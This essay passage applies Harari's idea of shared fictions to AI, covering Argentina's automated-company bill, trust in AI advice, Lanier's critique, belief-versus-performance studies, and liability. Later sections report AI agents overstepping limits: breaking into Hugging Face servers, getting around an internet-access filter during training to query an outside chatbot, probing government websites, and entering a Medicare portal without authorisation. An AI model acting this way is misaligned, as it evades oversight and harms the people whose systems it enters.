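Milei replied to Harari by citing *Sapiens*. He wrote that humanity's situation was not so different from the one Harari had described there, in which people use fictions to organise their collective work and benefit from technology. The reply is clever because an automated company would be a shared fiction of the kind Harari describes. But the fictions in *Sapiens* work through the people who believe in them, whereas software would carry out most of an automated company's actions, even though people would still supply the fiction.

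The government then partly backed down. On 19 August, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026), Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling party's senators, announced that automated companies would need somebody responsible for them. The wording was still under discussion. It matters because Bullrich promised "physical" people but also suggested that a legal person could sit on the board. If another company can fill that role, there is still the question of who runs that company. A rival bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, includes human responsibility in its title.

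### Advice that needs only one believer

An AI without legal standing can still have a lot of influence if people do what it recommends. According to Antena 3, Harari told The Economist that people are already moving their trust from other people to AI. At Davos he asked his audience whether they would follow a human investment consultant or an AI that has no feelings or life story but gives better advice.

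This trust differs from the trust behind a currency. A seller who is alone in accepting a token loses money, as the town's lone optimist did, but an investor makes money by following good advice even if nobody else does. So an AI adviser can start to influence events with a single believer. That believer should stop listening if the advice gives bad results, but not because of a rumour that other people have lost faith in it.

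But bad results are not always visible. Suppose a bank's system wrongly refuses 100 applicants who would have repaid their loans and wrongly approves 5 who then default. The bank sees the 5 defaults but never learns about the 100 wrongful refusals, because people who get no loan have no chance to repay it. The managers may conclude that the system is excellent, and other banks may buy it because the first bank is pleased with it. The banks' trust in the system then rests largely on one another's opinion, which makes it much more like trust in a currency.

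### Is AI itself a shared myth?

Some critics argue that the idea of AI as an agent is itself a shared story of the kind Harari describes. The best-known version of this argument comes from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft. In *The Myth of AI* (2014), a conversation published by the website Edge, he uses machine translation as his example. Translation programs need a constant supply of new sentences from human translators, because slang and current events keep changing. The programs' owners don't pay those translators, and Lanier argues that the myth of an independent machine makes it easier to forget them.

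Lanier's New Yorker essay *There Is No A.I.* (2023) applies this to language models, describing them as a new form of social collaboration in which a program combines things people have made. He would like companies to track whose work most influenced an output, so that those people could get credit and sometimes money. He had warned in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) that when a machine seems intelligent, we can't be sure whether it has improved or we have lowered our standards to make it look good.

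Lanier is right that talk of "the AI" hides a great deal of human work, which is close to Bender's complaint about the companies. But his argument is about where the material comes from. A human translator also learned every word from other people, and we don't conclude that her translation is a myth. We can know whose sentences trained the baker's system without knowing what picked the supplier on Tuesday afternoon.

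A narrower and more convincing claim is that expectations about *future* AI affect the world through the people who believe them. These expectations are usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do almost any mental work as well as a person. In the MIT Technology Review article *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025), Will Douglas Heaven compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory, partly because AGI is defined so flexibly that no failed prediction can refute the belief.

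One contract made AGI a status that people confer. OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025 that if OpenAI declared it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Between the two companies, a model would count as AGI because the panel accepted it, much as a piece of paper counts as twenty euros because people accept it. The panel's decision would affect some of Microsoft's rights but not what the model could do.

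Policy can follow expectations too. iProfesional quotes Bullrich defending the automated companies by saying that they were going to be very important and create new kinds of business. Argentina's senators were debating the liability of firms that hardly existed yet. Similarly, in 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason. Britain and the United States, afraid of falling behind, set up large programmes of their own, mainly because people believed in the Japanese machines. The Japanese project ended without the commercial success its planners had hoped for.

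### Telling belief and performance apart

The obvious reply to Lanier and Heaven is that people can believe in a technology that also works. In the 1840s, excited British investors drove up the price of railway shares, which then lost more than half their value. Investors had paid for the track because they believed in railways, but the trains still ran, and they carried passengers who thought railways were a swindle just as fast as those who didn't.

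AI's effects seem to come partly from what it does and partly from what people believe about it, and experiments can separate the two. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2024), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues told volunteers that an AI was adjusting the display during a task that involved telling letters apart. People tended to do somewhat better when they thought an AI was present, even if the researchers had said it would make them worse. There was no AI, so any improvement in the study came from belief alone.

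People can also believe that AI is speeding up their work when it is slowing them down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR randomly decided whether 16 programmers could use AI on each of their tasks. The programmers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI tools have improved so much since then that the 19 per cent figure is out of date, but the trial is a good reason not to rely on what users report.

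A fuller test would vary both things at once. Suppose researchers give bakers a program that forecasts how many loaves they will sell. Half get a real AI forecast and half get a simple average of past sales. Within each half, the researchers describe the program to some bakers as AI and to the others as a spreadsheet. The number of unsold loaves per day might look like this:

| | Bakers think it is a spreadsheet | Bakers think it is AI |
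|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 20 | 17 |
| Real AI forecast | 14 | 11 |

In these invented results, the baker's belief saves 3 loaves whichever program he has, perhaps because he takes the forecast more seriously. The AI saves 6 loaves whatever he believes. If the numbers had been 20 and 17 in both rows, the whole benefit would have come from Lanier's myth.

Cases where AI affects people without their having to believe in it are also good evidence for Harari's argument. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, and this didn't depend on anyone at Hugging Face expecting great things of AI. A company's share price is weaker evidence, because hopes about AI would raise it whether or not they were justified.

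The two effects are harder to separate for the industry as a whole, because people who believe in AI pay for the computers that make it better. In this respect AI partly resembles a currency, which has value because people expect it to. But expecting a computer to reason does not make it reason, and engineers who get funding may still fail, as Japan's did.

### How a currency stops and how an AI system stops

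Nobody can end a currency by switching off a machine. In 1993 Saddam Hussein's government announced that Iraq's old 25-dinar notes were no longer valid. People in the Kurdish north, which Baghdad no longer controlled, went on using them for another ten years, though no government promised to honour them. The notes kept their value because each shopkeeper expected the next one to take them.

OpenAI stopped some of its systems in 2026 while people believed in them as much as ever. On 18 August it said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

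The September pause went further. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident of better safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to other incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites during the summer. As OpenAI worded it, the pause did not cover conversations without tools. During the pause, those models, like a chat persona, could affect the world only through people who read what they wrote.

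The pauses show how much AI systems depend on resources that people control, and they count against any suggestion that AI has already escaped its makers. But they don't show that the systems weren't agents. A patient can make decisions before being anaesthetised, and a company can act before a court dissolves it. Whether something selects its own means depends on what it does while it is running. OpenAI had a reason to stop the September run because the agent had done something the company had not chosen.

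The power to stop a system is also limited, because the operator has to know that something is wrong and control the machines the system runs on. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on the 16th, but OpenAI did not work out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that a computer needs to run it, anybody with suitable hardware can keep a copy running, and the developer cannot shut it down.

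People also have to press the switch. Executives at OpenAI gave an order, and engineers carried it out because they accepted the executives' authority to give it. That authority is intersubjective, like a currency. Harari's shared stories therefore help keep AI under control, which gives him a better reason to worry about AI weakening people's trust in institutions than any comparison with knives.

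### Who answers for the Medicare portal

In October 2026 OpenAI had to appear before an Australian parliamentary hearing to answer for its agent, which had gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

OpenAI can be responsible for what its system selected even if the system was the agent, just as a man who lets his dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites someone. An employer can likewise be responsible when his delivery driver knocks down a cyclist, but in that case a court can also question the driver, fine him or take away his licence.

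In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's attempt to pass its responsibility to its chatbot. The chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When the airline refused to pay, he took it to the tribunal. Air Canada suggested, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to compensate him.

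If the chatbot had been a legal person, the airline might have won, and Moffatt would have had a claim against a program with no money. This practical argument against AI personhood doesn't depend on whether AI can decide. iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* makes a similar point about a company whose AI wrongly refuses someone credit. "The AI decided it" may be a correct explanation, but the victim needs someone to claim against. Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the agency that supervises companies in Buenos Aires, was harsher. According to La Nación's *Senado*, he told Argentina's senators in August that the bill's main purpose was to let business owners answer for nothing.

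A parliamentary hearing is a fairly weak way to hold a company to account. Members of parliament can question and embarrass it, but they would need a new law, or a court applying an old one, to penalise it. Still, the hearing depended on Australians recognising OpenAI as something that can answer for its actions, and on people who could speak for it. The agent that had opened the portal had no such standing, and the committee could have called only the company in its place.
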